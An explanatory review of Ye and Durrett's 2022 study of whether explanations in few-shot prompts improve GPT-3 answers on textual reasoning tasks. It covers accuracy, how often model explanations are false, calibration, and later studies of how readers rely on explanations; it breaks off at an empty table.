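# Ye and Durrett (2022) on unreliable explanations from GPT-3

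## What did Ye and Durrett test, and did explanations improve the answers?

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Xi Ye and Greg Durrett, 2022) tested whether large language models answer questions about short texts better when the prompt contains explanations. Only the newest of the four models tested improved a lot. For the other three, the gain was small to moderate at best, and accuracy fell in some settings. Many of the explanations the models wrote were false, but the false explanations were useful for spotting wrong answers.

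A large language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In few-shot prompting, a user gives the model a handful of solved examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. By 2022, several groups were adding an explanation to each solved example, hoping that the model would imitate the explanations and reach better answers as a result.

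### The three prompt formats

Ye and Durrett built one of their test sets, SYNTH, from artificial passages about who does what to whom. One passage has eight short sentences, which boil down to this:

| | ...a student | ...a plumber |
|---|---|---|
| agrees with... | Christopher (with Kevin) | Tiffany (with Matthew) |
| hangs out with... | Mary (with Danielle) | James (with Thomas) |

The question is "Who hangs out with a student?" and the answer is Mary. As a solved example in a prompt, it can take three forms:

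- With no explanation, the example ends in the bare answer, "Mary".
- In explain-then-predict (E-P), the reason comes first, "Because Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle", and only then the conclusion, "the answer is Mary".
- In predict-then-explain (P-E), the answer leads: "Mary, because Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle".

The order matters because a model computes each token only from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Ye and Durrett used greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable next token, so chance plays no part. Under P-E, the model picks its answer from P(answer | prompt) and then its explanation from P(explanation | prompt, answer), so the explanation cannot affect the answer. Under E-P, the model picks the explanation from P(explanation | prompt) and then the answer from P(answer | prompt, explanation), so the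 quality of the explanation can affect whether the answer is right.

P-E can still change accuracy, because the explanations in the solved examples are part of the prompt. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) moved the reasoning in their examples to after the answer and got about the same accuracy on math word problems as with no reasoning. More recent models seem to respond to a simple instruction. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to answer immediately and then justify the answer, and accuracy rose in 84.62% of 117 pairings of model and benchmark. Many of these gains started from low accuracy (Llama-3.1 8B went from 7.1% to 11.6% on one set of competition problems), but they must come from the instruction, since the models write the justification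 after the answer.

### The test sets and the models

Each of the three test sets had 250 items. For SYNTH, Ye and Durrett drew names from a pool of 50, and verbs and professions from pools of 30 each. Every passage combines two verbs with two professions into four chains of two sentences, as in the table above. Each verb and each profession occurs in two chains, so a model has to combine two facts to answer the question. The task is harder than its regular wording suggests. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, needed roughly 500 training examples to get close to 100% accuracy.

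Because of this symmetry, a model that matched only the verb, or only the profession, would narrow the field to two people and be right half the time. The original GPT-3 scored 49.5% on SYNTH without explanations. In all four wrong answers that Ye and Durrett print as examples, the person named matches the verb but not the profession. These errors are what one would expect from a model that uses half of the question, though four hand-picked examples are weak evidence.

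ADVHOTPOT consists of questions on encyclopedia passages, with distractors written to mislead. One question asks for the birth year of the journalist who founded the Australian Associated Press. The model has to find the founder, Keith Murdoch, in one paragraph and his birth year, 1885, in another. Two other paragraphs describe invented journalists with very similar biographies, born in 1895 and 1896. Ye and Durrett cut the eight distractor paragraphs per question to two and trimmed the rest, because otherwise only two or three examples would have fit in a prompt. They also judged the answers by hand, because automatic scoring would give "United States" no credit where the answer key had "US".

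The error rate on ADVHOTPOT is artificial because Ye and Durrett ran GPT-3 on 1,000 questions, then sampled 125 it had answered correctly and 125 it had answered incorrectly. This selection produces a score near 50%, which doesn't measure how often GPT-3 fails on such questions in general. Comparisons between prompt formats on the same 250 questions still make sense.

E-SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to judge whether the second is true, false or neither, given the first. For example, if the first sentence describes a person in black who is bowling and the second is "The person is a girl", the right label is "Neither", with the explanation "because not every person is a girl". This explanation uses some common sense, whereas explanations in the other two datasets, SYNTH and ADVHOTPOT, mostly repeat facts from the passage.

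The four models were OPT-175B, an openly available model from Meta; davinci, the original GPT-3; text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions; and its successor, text-davinci-002. Ye and Durrett ran most of the study on text-davinci-001. Each prompt contained 16 solved examples for SYNTH, 6 for ADVHOTPOT and 32 for E-SNLI. The choice of examples can change the results considerably, so they repeated each run with five different draws of examples and averaged the results. This cost about $1,200 per model at OpenAI's August 2022 prices, so they limited the test sets to 250 items.

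### Accuracy with and without explanations

For text-davinci-001 the results were as follows, in percent correct, with the change from the plain prompt in brackets:

| Test set | No explanation | E-P | P-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 54.8 | 58.5 (+3.7) | 53.6 (−1.2) |
| ADVHOTPOT | 53.2 | 58.2 (+5.0) | 51.5 (−1.7) |
| E-SNLI | 56.8 | 41.8 (−15.0) | 59.4 (+2.6) |

(Anyone who checks these figures against the paper should use its results table. A sentence in the running text misprints the ADVHOTPOT gain with numbers from E-SNLI.)

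On every test set, one of the two formats beat the plain prompt by 2.6 to 5 points, but the better format varied. On E-SNLI, E-P scored 15 points below the plain prompt. Averaged over the three sets, the plain prompt scored 54.9%, P-E 54.8% and E-P 52.8%. Getting the gains therefore requires labelled data to find out which format suits the task.

The smaller differences are also close to the size of the noise. At an accuracy near 50%, a single run over 250 items has a standard error of about 3 points. Using the same items for every format makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but on ADVHOTPOT the E-P score also had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across draws of examples. The drop on E-SNLI is far too large for either kind of noise to explain.

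Results for the original GPT-3 were similarly mixed. E-P lowered its SYNTH score from 49.5% to 47.1% but raised its ADVHOTPOT score from 49.1% to 54.1%. E-P had a much larger effect on text-davinci-002, raising its SYNTH score from 72.0% to 86.9% and removing more than half of its errors.

### How fragile the gains were

A SYNTH explanation consists of two facts, and they can come in either order. In the main experiment the profession came first ("Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle"). Ye and Durrett also tried the reverse, "Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student", which follows the chain from one end to the other and might seem easier to produce. It did worse:

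| Model | No explanation | E-P, main order | E-P, reversed | P-E, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 49.5 | 47.1 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| text-davinci-001 | 54.8 | 58.5 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 | 86.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |

For text-davinci-001, swapping two short clauses turned a gain of 3.7 points into a loss of 4.2. For text-davinci-002, it shrank a gain of 14.9 points to 3.3. A plausible reason is that the reversed explanation opens with "Mary", so the model has to choose its answer with the first word it writes, which removes most of the difference between E-P and P-E. That can't fully explain the result, though, since P-E did better than E-P with all three models when the clauses were reversed.

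The order of the clauses also affected the paper's conclusions. In the first version, from May 2022, Ye and Durrett tested a single model, used the reversed order on SYNTH, and concluded that explanations do not consistently help. In the October 2022 version, they added more models and softened the claim, reporting "small to moderate" improvements for the three weaker models and a larger benefit for text-davinci-002. Both conclusions fit their data, but the change shows how much a general claim about explanations could depend on a single choice of wording and model.

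Other researchers had found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" improves reasoning, so Ye and Durrett put it in front of the explanations in the E-P examples. They found no significant improvement anywhere. With text-davinci-001, the score fell from 58.5% to 58.0% on SYNTH and from 58.2% to 58.0% on ADVHOTPOT. With davinci, it fell from 54.1% to 50.1% on ADVHOTPOT.

### Why arithmetic looked so different

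These results came out when enthusiasm for explanations in prompts was high, and for good reason. Wei and colleagues had introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples contain step-by-step reasoning before the answer. E-P is an early form of the same idea. With eight such examples, the largest GPT and Google PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Wei and colleagues also reported gains on tasks that resemble running a small program, such as tracking a coin through a series of flips. Three people wrote the reasoning independently, one of them in two styles, and every version beat the plain prompt by a large margin.

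Ye and Durrett's results differ from those of Wei and colleagues partly because of the models tested. The largest GPT-3 model that Wei and colleagues tested was text-davinci-002, the same model that gained nearly 15 points on SYNTH. They also found no benefit below roughly 100 billion parameters. But size can't be the only factor, because OPT-175B and davinci were well above that size and gained little.

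The other part is the type of task. Even with the best models, Wei and colleagues saw little improvement or a decline on single-step arithmetic problems. A four-step word problem has intermediate results that a model can write down and use, while "The person is a girl" leaves nothing to work out. If this is right, explanations should help wherever there is something to compute and do little elsewhere.

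Two years later, Ye, Durrett and eight co-authors tested that in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024). They went through 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought improved accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. They did not count this difference as an improvement because chain of thought uses more computation.

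They then ran 14 models of the time on 20 datasets and saw the same split. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. To see why, they separated making a plan from carrying it out. Most of the gain came from working through the steps one by one rather than from having a plan, and an ordinary program such as a Python interpreter carried out the steps even better.

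MuSiQue is the dataset most relevant to Ye and Durrett's test sets because its questions, like ADVHOTPOT's, require a model to combine facts from several passages. Sprague and colleagues found no overall improvement on MuSiQue, but they did find significant gains on two sets of multi-step questions in ordinary language, StrategyQA (for 10 of the 14 models) and MuSR (for 6). SYNTH is closer to the symbolic tasks because, although it is written as sentences about students and plumbers, answering its questions amounts to a lookup in a small table.

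All of this concerns models that reason because a prompt asks them to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, but the evidence is mixed on whether this helps with questions about what characters in a story know or believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on three benchmarks of such questions. The reasoning models led on one, lost every pairing on another, and lost most pairings on the third.

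### Explanations in prompts in 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the original experiment gives a more favorable answer overall, though not on E-SNLI. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, gave six solved examples to GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model, and varied who had written the explanations. On E-SNLI the four models averaged:

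| Explanations in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.4 |
| Written by people | 72.6 |
| Written by the model under test | 71.1 |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 |
| Written by o3-mini | 60.8 |

The set has only 168 items, so the 0.2-point lead of the human explanations is negligible. The poor result for o3-mini's explanations comes mainly from two models. Llama-3.3 70B fell from 73.5% to 43.5% and Mistral 7B from 67.9% to 47.2%, while GPT-4o-mini improved slightly. For this dataset, Dhaini and colleagues had told the models that wrote explanations for other models not to hint at the correct label, which may have left some examples with reasons that didn't support any particular label.

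Other classification tasks showed much larger gains. With o3-mini's explanations in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 58.7% to 81.4% at picking the sarcastic one of two sentences, and from 67.1% to 91.6% at evaluating logical expressions such as "not ( True ) and ( True )". Some of the gain came from working step by step, because these prompts also had the model write its own explanation before answering. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without any examples gave 75.2% on sarcasm and 80.6% on logical expressions. Sprague and colleagues would predict a gain on logical expressions but not on sarcasm, so the sarcasm result is better evidence that explanations can help with language too.

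Dhaini and colleagues made a design choice that probably favors explanations. They took their solved examples from questions that the model under test had got wrong when it saw no examples, on the theory that a model learns more from corrections than from confirmations. Examples that the model had got right worked less well. Ye and Durrett did not pick their examples this way, so their small gains are not directly comparable to the larger ones of 2026.

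## How often were the explanations false?

Ye and Durrett checked whether the explanations were factual and consistent. An explanation is factual if its statements are true to the text supplied with the question, and consistent if the model's answer follows from it, whether or not it is factual. Between one in twelve and nearly half of the explanations were not factual, depending on the model and the prompt format. Most were consistent.

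### How to judge an explanation

A program judged the SYNTH explanations. Each question has the form "Who [verb] a [profession]?", and the models almost always copied the pattern of the example explanations, "B is a [profession] and A [verb] B". The program counted an explanation as factual if both clauses appeared word for word in the passage. It counted an explanation as consistent if the explanation used the question's verb and profession, named the same B in both clauses, and gave the model's answer as A.

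On ADVHOTPOT, Ye and Durrett read the explanations and judged them by hand. They both labelled 100 of the E-P explanations, and their verdicts on factuality had a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. If both judges call about 80% of explanations factual, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A kappa of 0.85 then means they gave the same verdict on about 95 of the 100 explanations, which is good agreement. Ye and Durrett give no kappa for consistency.

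On E-SNLI, Ye and Durrett judged only consistency, because the text often neither confirms nor contradicts a common-sense explanation such as "not every person is a girl". They skipped E-P on this test set because E-P's accuracy had been so poor.

The rates below come from a single draw of prompt examples per setting, so they are noisier than the averaged accuracy figures. For example, accuracy was 62.0% in the draw used for the ADVHOTPOT E-P rates, compared with an average of 58.2%.

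### Two ways to go wrong

One SYNTH passage contains these four chains:

- Matthew calls Richard, who is a governor.
- Tiffany calls Nicholas, who is a musician.
- Megan supervises Adam, who is a governor.
- Robert supervises Elizabeth, who is a musician.

The question is "Who calls a governor?" and the right answer is Matthew. Under P-E, the model wrote "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas." This explanation is consistent, because it supports the answer "Tiffany", but it is not factual. Tiffany does call Nicholas, but he is not a governor, and the explanation would not support the answer without that false claim.

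The false detail often comes from elsewhere in the same text. One ADVHOTPOT question is about the nationality of the photographer who did the artwork for the song "Crestfallen". The model named the right photographer, Yelena Yemchuk, but called her Croatian. The passage describes her as Ukrainian, and the Croatian is a different photographer mentioned in a distractor paragraph.

An explanation can also be factual without being consistent. When asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, the model correctly wrote that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, but answered "George Atzerodt". Other inconsistencies are milder. When asked where a basketball team is based, the model answered with the team's name, although its explanation correctly placed the team in Ellesmere Port.

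Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A reader can see from the two birth dates that the answer about Atzerodt is wrong, but has to go back to the passage to learn that Nicholas is not a governor.

### The rates

The percentages of factual and consistent explanations were as follows:

| Model | Test set and format | Factual | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | SYNTH, E-P | 72.8 | 64.8 |
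| text-davinci-001 | SYNTH, P-E | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-001 | ADVHOTPOT, E-P | 79.6 | 91.2 |
| text-davinci-001 | ADVHOTPOT, P-E | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | E-SNLI, P-E | not judged | 98.8 |
| OPT-175B | SYNTH, E-P | 77.2 | 47.2 |
| OPT-175B | SYNTH, P-E | 64.0 | 81.2 |
| davinci | SYNTH, E-P | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| davinci | SYNTH, P-E | 52.4 | 83.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | SYNTH, E-P | 91.6 | 85.2 |
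| text-davinci-002 | SYNTH, P-E | 83.2 | 96.4 |

The lowest rate of false explanations for these eight-sentence passages was 8.4%, for text-davinci-002 with E-P, and the highest was 48.4%, for text-davinci-001 with P-E. The ADVHOTPOT rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions, because GPT-3 had already got half of the questions in that test set wrong.

Ye and Durrett conclude from these results that the models' explanations tend to be consistent but are less likely to be factual. This is true of every P-E row where they judged both properties, and of ADVHOTPOT with E-P. On SYNTH with E-P, however, explanations from three of the four models were more often factual than consistent. An explanation can be factual but inconsistent if it states two facts that don't answer the question. For example, "Adam is a governor and Megan supervises Adam" is true in the passage above, but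 the question was about who calls a governor.

The exception disappears when the two clauses of the explanation change places. With the reversed wording ("Tiffany calls Nicholas and Nicholas is a governor"), 97.6% of text-davinci-001's E-P explanations were consistent, up from 64.8%, but only 53.6% were factual, down from 72.8%. For text-davinci-002, consistency rose from 85.2% to 100% and factuality fell from 91.6% to 79.6%. This fits the order of the reversed explanation, which opens with the answer. Once the model has written "Tiffany", it can only finish a consistent explanation by misstating something.

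### Do false explanations mislead readers?

Ye and Durrett warn that the explanations look convincing and may deceive users into believing wrong answers. They did not test this, which would take an experiment with readers. They defined consistency by whether a human would see the answer as following from the explanation, but they judged this themselves or with a program.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran one with 308 American adults, having registered their analysis plan in advance. Each participant answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. ChatGPT had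 written the explanations, including those for the wrong answers. The percentages of participants who gave the same answer as Theta were:

| Shown with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

When responses had no sources, adding an explanation to a wrong answer cut participants' accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%. Participants often agreed with wrong answers even without an explanation, probably because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what participants would have guessed. Explanations raised agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones. If Theta is right half the time, the table implies that explanations raise overall accuracy slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%.

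More worryingly, participants couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated Theta's justifications 5.52 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves than when the explanations were coherent or absent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions. One claimed that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's people, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million. Three explanations are a small sample, and the researchers had not deliberately inserted the contradictions, but the result suggests that readers can catch inconsistencies like the one in the Atzerodt example. On SYNTH, only 4.8% of text-davinci-001's P-E explanations were inconsistent, while 48.4% were false, so readers could not have caught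 most of its errors there by looking for contradictions.

Other recent evidence is more mixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates answers to Indian engineering entrance exam problems, most of which were too hard for them. Participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers with no explanation, 58.0% with an explanation arguing for the answer, 54.0% with the model's full reasoning trace, and 46.9% with arguments for and against. The abstract says reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but in these figures the traces raised acceptance only of right answers, from 60.4% to 75.0%. With 25 people per condition, each judging four wrong answers, even the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% could be noise.

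In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations helped people catch errors. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, participants recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its explanations, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answers. They also agreed with more of its right answers when they saw explanations (89.2% compared with 62.5%). One possible reason is that LSAT questions typically include the argument they are about, so readers can check an explanation against it. Participants in the other two experiments mostly had nothing to check against except the sources in some of Theta's responses, which reduced agreement with wrong answers. If being able to check is the reason, false explanations like those on SYNTH would do the most harm to users who don't reread the passage.

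### Reasoning about a supplied text in 2026

Pham, Le and Luu (2026) report the closest current counterpart to these rates in *GRACE*. They gave ten models a text and a question, asked for step-by-step reasoning with citations, and had people label 2,044 of the resulting steps. A step passed if the text supported every claim in it, either directly or by valid deduction. This standard is stricter than factuality, because a step fails if it adds a true statement from outside the text or draws a bad inference from true statements.

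On MuSiQue and 2WikiMHQA, two sets of multi-step questions about encyclopedia passages, 44.0% and 49.0% of the steps failed. On two sets of exam questions about short arguments, about 30% of the steps failed. Failure rates by model ranged from 16.1% for Gemma-4-31B to 58.1% for GPT-4o-mini.

These numbers aren't typical rates, though they look as bad as those of 2022. To keep the test set difficult, Pham and colleagues filled it with reasoning that three AI judges had disagreed about, which left out easy cases. They also tested no flagship models. Eight of the ten were open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. The results show that current models of this size still produce unsupported steps, and that the larger ones produce fewer, but not how often a user would encounter one.

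The Nicholas mistake is also still common. *GRACE* has an error category called "confusion" for steps that attach information from the text to the wrong person or thing, or that reverse a relationship. When two AI models reviewed a larger pool of reasoning about encyclopedia passages, confusion accounted for 47.2% of the errors that one model found and 44.2% of those that the other found.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, also report a high rate, but it measures errors of memory rather than misreadings of a supplied text. They tested six small open models on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories and articles. The models had trained on the stories earlier and received only the title and author with each question. In reasoning that led to a right answer, 44% to 55% of the sentences contained a false fact,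 as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

Lack of knowledge is often not the reason for a false statement. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,500 questions from a dataset for training mathematical reasoning. For each wrong answer, a larger model located the faulty step. If the fault was a false fact, the larger model turned that fact into a separate question and put it to the small model on its own. The 2,500 attempts came out like this:

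| Outcome | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 66.32 |
| Misstated a fact that the model got right when asked alone | 22.76 |
| Contradicted the context | 7.12 |
| Misstated a fact that the model also got wrong when asked alone | 3.80 |

About two thirds of the wrong answers involved a fact that the model could state correctly. Such cases made up 22.76% of all attempts according to one judge model and 21.00% according to a second. Some may be due to chance, since a model that answers with some randomness can fail once and succeed the next time. But Hu and colleagues also found that surrounding text can lower accuracy. When they added irrelevant conditions to grade-school math problems, without changing the solutions, the model's accuracy fell from 89.69% to 75.13%. The accuracy of a version trained to reason at length fell from 94.76% to 81.50%.

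The Nicholas error may have a similar cause. The passage gives his profession in a four-word sentence, and the model would probably have named it correctly if asked "What does Nicholas do?" Ye and Durrett did not try this, and the evidence from 2026 comes from math problems and 4-billion-parameter models, so the connection is a guess.

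## Can a false explanation reveal a wrong answer?

A false explanation usually comes with a wrong answer. For text-davinci-001, this was true of 86% of false explanations on SYNTH with P-E and 94% on ADVHOTPOT with E-P. The share of wrong answers caught by checking for false explanations varies much more, from 42% to 92%.

### Why it works on SYNTH

Only one person in a SYNTH passage fits the question, so every wrong answer must come with an explanation that is false, inconsistent or both. When nearly all of a model's explanations are consistent, nearly every wrong answer must come with a false explanation.

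A false explanation does not guarantee a wrong answer. In the passage where Matthew calls Richard, who is a governor, a model could write "Matthew, because Nicholas is a governor and Matthew calls Nicholas." The answer would be right even though the explanation is false. Such cases are logically possible, so how often they occur has to be measured.

Ye and Durrett report how often a factual explanation came with a right answer or a false explanation with a wrong one. For text-davinci-001, this happened in 89.6% of P-E cases but only 66.4% of E-P cases, where many more explanations were inconsistent. Reversing the two clauses made almost all explanations consistent, and the rate rose to 98.4% for P-E and 97.2% for E-P. With the reversed order, davinci and text-davinci-002 also scored between 94.8% and 98.4%.

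### What the counts look like

The paper does not print the number of cases of each type for every setting, but its percentages determine them. On ADVHOTPOT with E-P, 155 of the 250 answers were right, 199 explanations were factual, and truth and correctness matched in 200 cases. Adding these three numbers counts every right answer with a factual explanation three times and every other case once, so there were (155 + 199 + 200 − 250) / 2 = 152 of them. The other counts follow by subtraction. These are the derived figures for text-davinci-001:

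| | SYNTH, P-E | SYNTH, E-P | ADVHOTPOT, E-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, factual explanation | 120 | 122 | 152 |
| Right answer, false explanation | 17 | 24 | 3 |
| Wrong answer, factual explanation | 9 | 60 | 47 |
| Wrong answer, false explanation | 104 | 44 | 48 |
| False explanations that came with a wrong answer | 86% | 65% | 94% |
| Wrong answers that came with a false explanation | 92% | 42% | 51% |

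On SYNTH with P-E, only nine wrong answers had a factual explanation. By the argument above, all nine explanations must have been inconsistent. This matches the paper's consistency figures, which also give nine wrong answers with inconsistent explanations.

E-P gave a much weaker signal on SYNTH, because 60 wrong answers had a factual explanation. *Effective Use of Explanations in Few-Shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye, 2023) gives an example. In the passage, Christopher helps Kelly, who is a chef, and Angela helps Jessica, who is a farmer. Asked who helps a farmer, the model wrote "Jessica is a farmer and Christopher helps Kelly" and answered "Christopher". Both clauses are true, but they belong to different chains. A program would catch all 60 of these wrong answers if it checked explanations for consistency as well as truth.

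On ADVHOTPOT, an answer with a false explanation was almost always wrong. Only 3 of the 51 such answers were right. Discarding all 51 would raise accuracy from 62.0% to 76.4%. Nearly a quarter of the remaining answers would still be wrong, so a factual explanation was only weak evidence of a right answer.

Adding a consistency check would not fix this, although it does on SYNTH. Only 22 of the 250 explanations were inconsistent, so at least 25 of the 47 wrong answers with factual explanations also had consistent ones. One possible reason is that the distractor paragraphs contain invented facts, so an explanation can match the text and still be about the wrong person.

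The 94% on ADVHOTPOT is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, for two reasons. First, the test set has an unusually large share of questions that the model gets wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time, and the rates of false explanations among its right answers and among its wrong answers each stayed as they were in the test, about 74% of false explanations would come with a wrong answer. Second, Ye and Durrett judged both the answers and the explanations by hand, and someone who already knows that an answer is wrong may look harder for a flaw in the explanation.

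### Rejecting answers with false explanations

The simplest way to use this signal is to reject any answer whose explanation is false and try the next one. Ye and Durrett did this on SYNTH with P-E. They took text-davinci-001's five most probable answers to each question, the most that OpenAI's interface would return, along with the explanation for each. A program went through the answers from most to least probable and chose the first one with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. Neither RoBERTa nor DeBERTa, another small model, got above 50% after training on 16 examples, the number in the GPT-3 prompt.

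In the first version of the paper, the same procedure raised accuracy from 54.8% to 84.2%. The larger gain is expected because that version used the reversed clause order. With the main order, a wrong answer can pass the check if its explanation is factual but inconsistent.

This check demonstrates the principle well but is not yet a useful tool. A program that can look up "Nicholas is a governor" in a SYNTH passage could just as easily look up the answer. The check becomes useful on texts that no such program can handle, but it is also much harder to automate on those texts.

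### A calibrator based on word overlap

For the other two test sets, Ye and Durrett replaced the exact check with a rough score and trained a calibrator, a small model that adjusts GPT-3's confidence to match how often it is right:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

GPT-3 supplies p. On E-SNLI, p lists the probabilities of the three labels, and on ADVHOTPOT it is the probability of GPT-3's answer. The number v is meant to approximate how factual the explanation is. The calibrator appends v to p, multiplies the result by the weights W and adds the constants b. The softmax function then turns the result into probabilities that add up to 1. Only W and b are trained, so a few dozen extra labelled examples are enough, and people don't need to write explanations for them.

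On ADVHOTPOT, v measures word overlap. For each sentence of the explanation, the program finds the paragraph that contains the largest share of the sentence's words. The lowest of these shares is the explanation's score, because one false sentence makes the whole explanation false.

One question is how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. According to the passage, she is best known for "Seito Shokun!", whose chapters fill 24 volumes. The expected answer is 24, which counts volumes as chapters. The number 64 appears in a distractor paragraph about an invented title. The model's explanation was that her most famous manga is "Seito Shokun!" and that it has 64 chapters, and its answer was 64.

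The score depends a little on how one counts words. Ignoring punctuation, capitals, the possessive "'s" and the opening "First" and "Second", it works out like this:

| Sentence | Words not in the best paragraph | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Yōko Shōji's most famous manga is Seito Shokun | most, famous | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Seito Shokun has 64 chapters | has, 64 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| The same sentence with the right number, 24 | has | 4/5 = 0.80 |

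The false explanation therefore scores 0.60. With the right number it would score 0.75, because the first sentence would then have the lowest score. The false "64" lowers the second sentence's score by the same amount as the harmless "has", and the first sentence loses a quarter of its score because it uses "most famous" instead of the passage's "best known".

A false explanation can even score higher than a true one. The model's false explanation "Yelena Yemchuk is Croatian photographer" scores 0.80 by the same count, because four of its five words appear in the paragraph about her. The corrected explanation about Yōko Shōji scores lower. In the first version of the paper, Ye and Durrett called word overlap a weak signal of correctness and suggested that a stronger language model could do the checking.

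On E-SNLI, v is the share of the explanation's words that also appear in the first sentence of the pair, which is a poor measure of whether the explanation is true. "Not every person is a girl" is a good explanation, but it scores only 0.33 because just two of its six words appear in the sentence about the person bowling. For a sentence about two construction workers in a truck, the model wrote "two people are outside a truck", which is false but scores 0.50. If the score helps on this test set, that may be because overlap differs between the three labels, though the paper does not test this.

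### How much the explanations contributed

The calibrator trains on extra labels, which could improve accuracy without any help from explanations. Ye and Durrett therefore also trained calibrators on GPT-3's probabilities alone. On E-SNLI, accuracy in percent was:

| Method | 32 labels | 64 labels | 96 labels | 128 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations, calibrated on probabilities | 61.9 | 62.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
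| P-E, calibrated on probabilities | 64.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| P-E, calibrated on probabilities and overlap | 64.2 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.5 |

With 32 labels, the overlap score added nothing. With 128, the full method scored 11.7 points above the uncalibrated plain prompt, which scored 56.8%. Calibrating the plain prompt with the extra labels added 7.1 of those points, switching to P-E added 1.5, and the overlap score added 3.1. Explanations therefore account for 4.6 of the 11.7 points.

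Extra labels helped less when used in other ways. RoBERTa scored only 54.9% after training on all 128 labeled examples, and choosing the solved examples most similar to each new question raised the plain prompt's score to 58.9%.

On ADVHOTPOT the calibrator can help decide which answers to trust, but it cannot change an answer because it receives the probability of only one. To measure how much it helps, Ye and Durrett ranked the answers by confidence and plotted accuracy against coverage, the share of questions answered when the model skips those it is least confident about. The area under this curve (AUC) is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage.

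With 64 labels, the calibrator raised the AUC of E-P from 64.4 to 68.8. The plain prompt scored 59.6. (The paper's running text puts the calibrator's lead over the plain prompt at 7 points, but that fits the version with similar solved examples, which scored 61.3. The lead over the ordinary plain prompt is 9.2 points.)

An AUC of 68.8 is hard to interpret without knowing the possible range. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the AUC would equal overall accuracy, which was 58.2% for E-P. If every right answer ranked above every wrong one, accuracy would stay at 100% until the right answers ran out and then decline, giving an area of a(1 − ln a) for an overall accuracy of a, or about 89.7% here. Uncalibrated E-P was about a fifth of the way from the first value to the second, and the calibrator raised that to about a third.

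The extra labels alone can't explain this gain. Rescaling a single probability doesn't change how the answers rank as long as higher still means more confident, so the calibrator needed a second signal to improve the AUC. Another calibrator, which used text features from RoBERTa as its second signal, gained less. The overlap score also raised P-E's AUC from 58.4 to 62.6.

### Does the link hold for newer models?

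Ye and Durrett used word overlap to approximate a check of whether explanations were true. By 2026, language models were doing that check. False statements are still linked to wrong answers, but newer models write much longer reasoning, which leaves more room for mistakes that don't affect the answer.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, gave Gemini-2.5-Flash two sets of 1,000 factual questions and sampled 100 answers to each, with reasoning. A model extracted the facts stated in the reasoning, and another call to Gemini checked each one with a web search. These were facts about the world, since the questions came without a text. The percentages of right answers were:

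| Test set | All stated facts true | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
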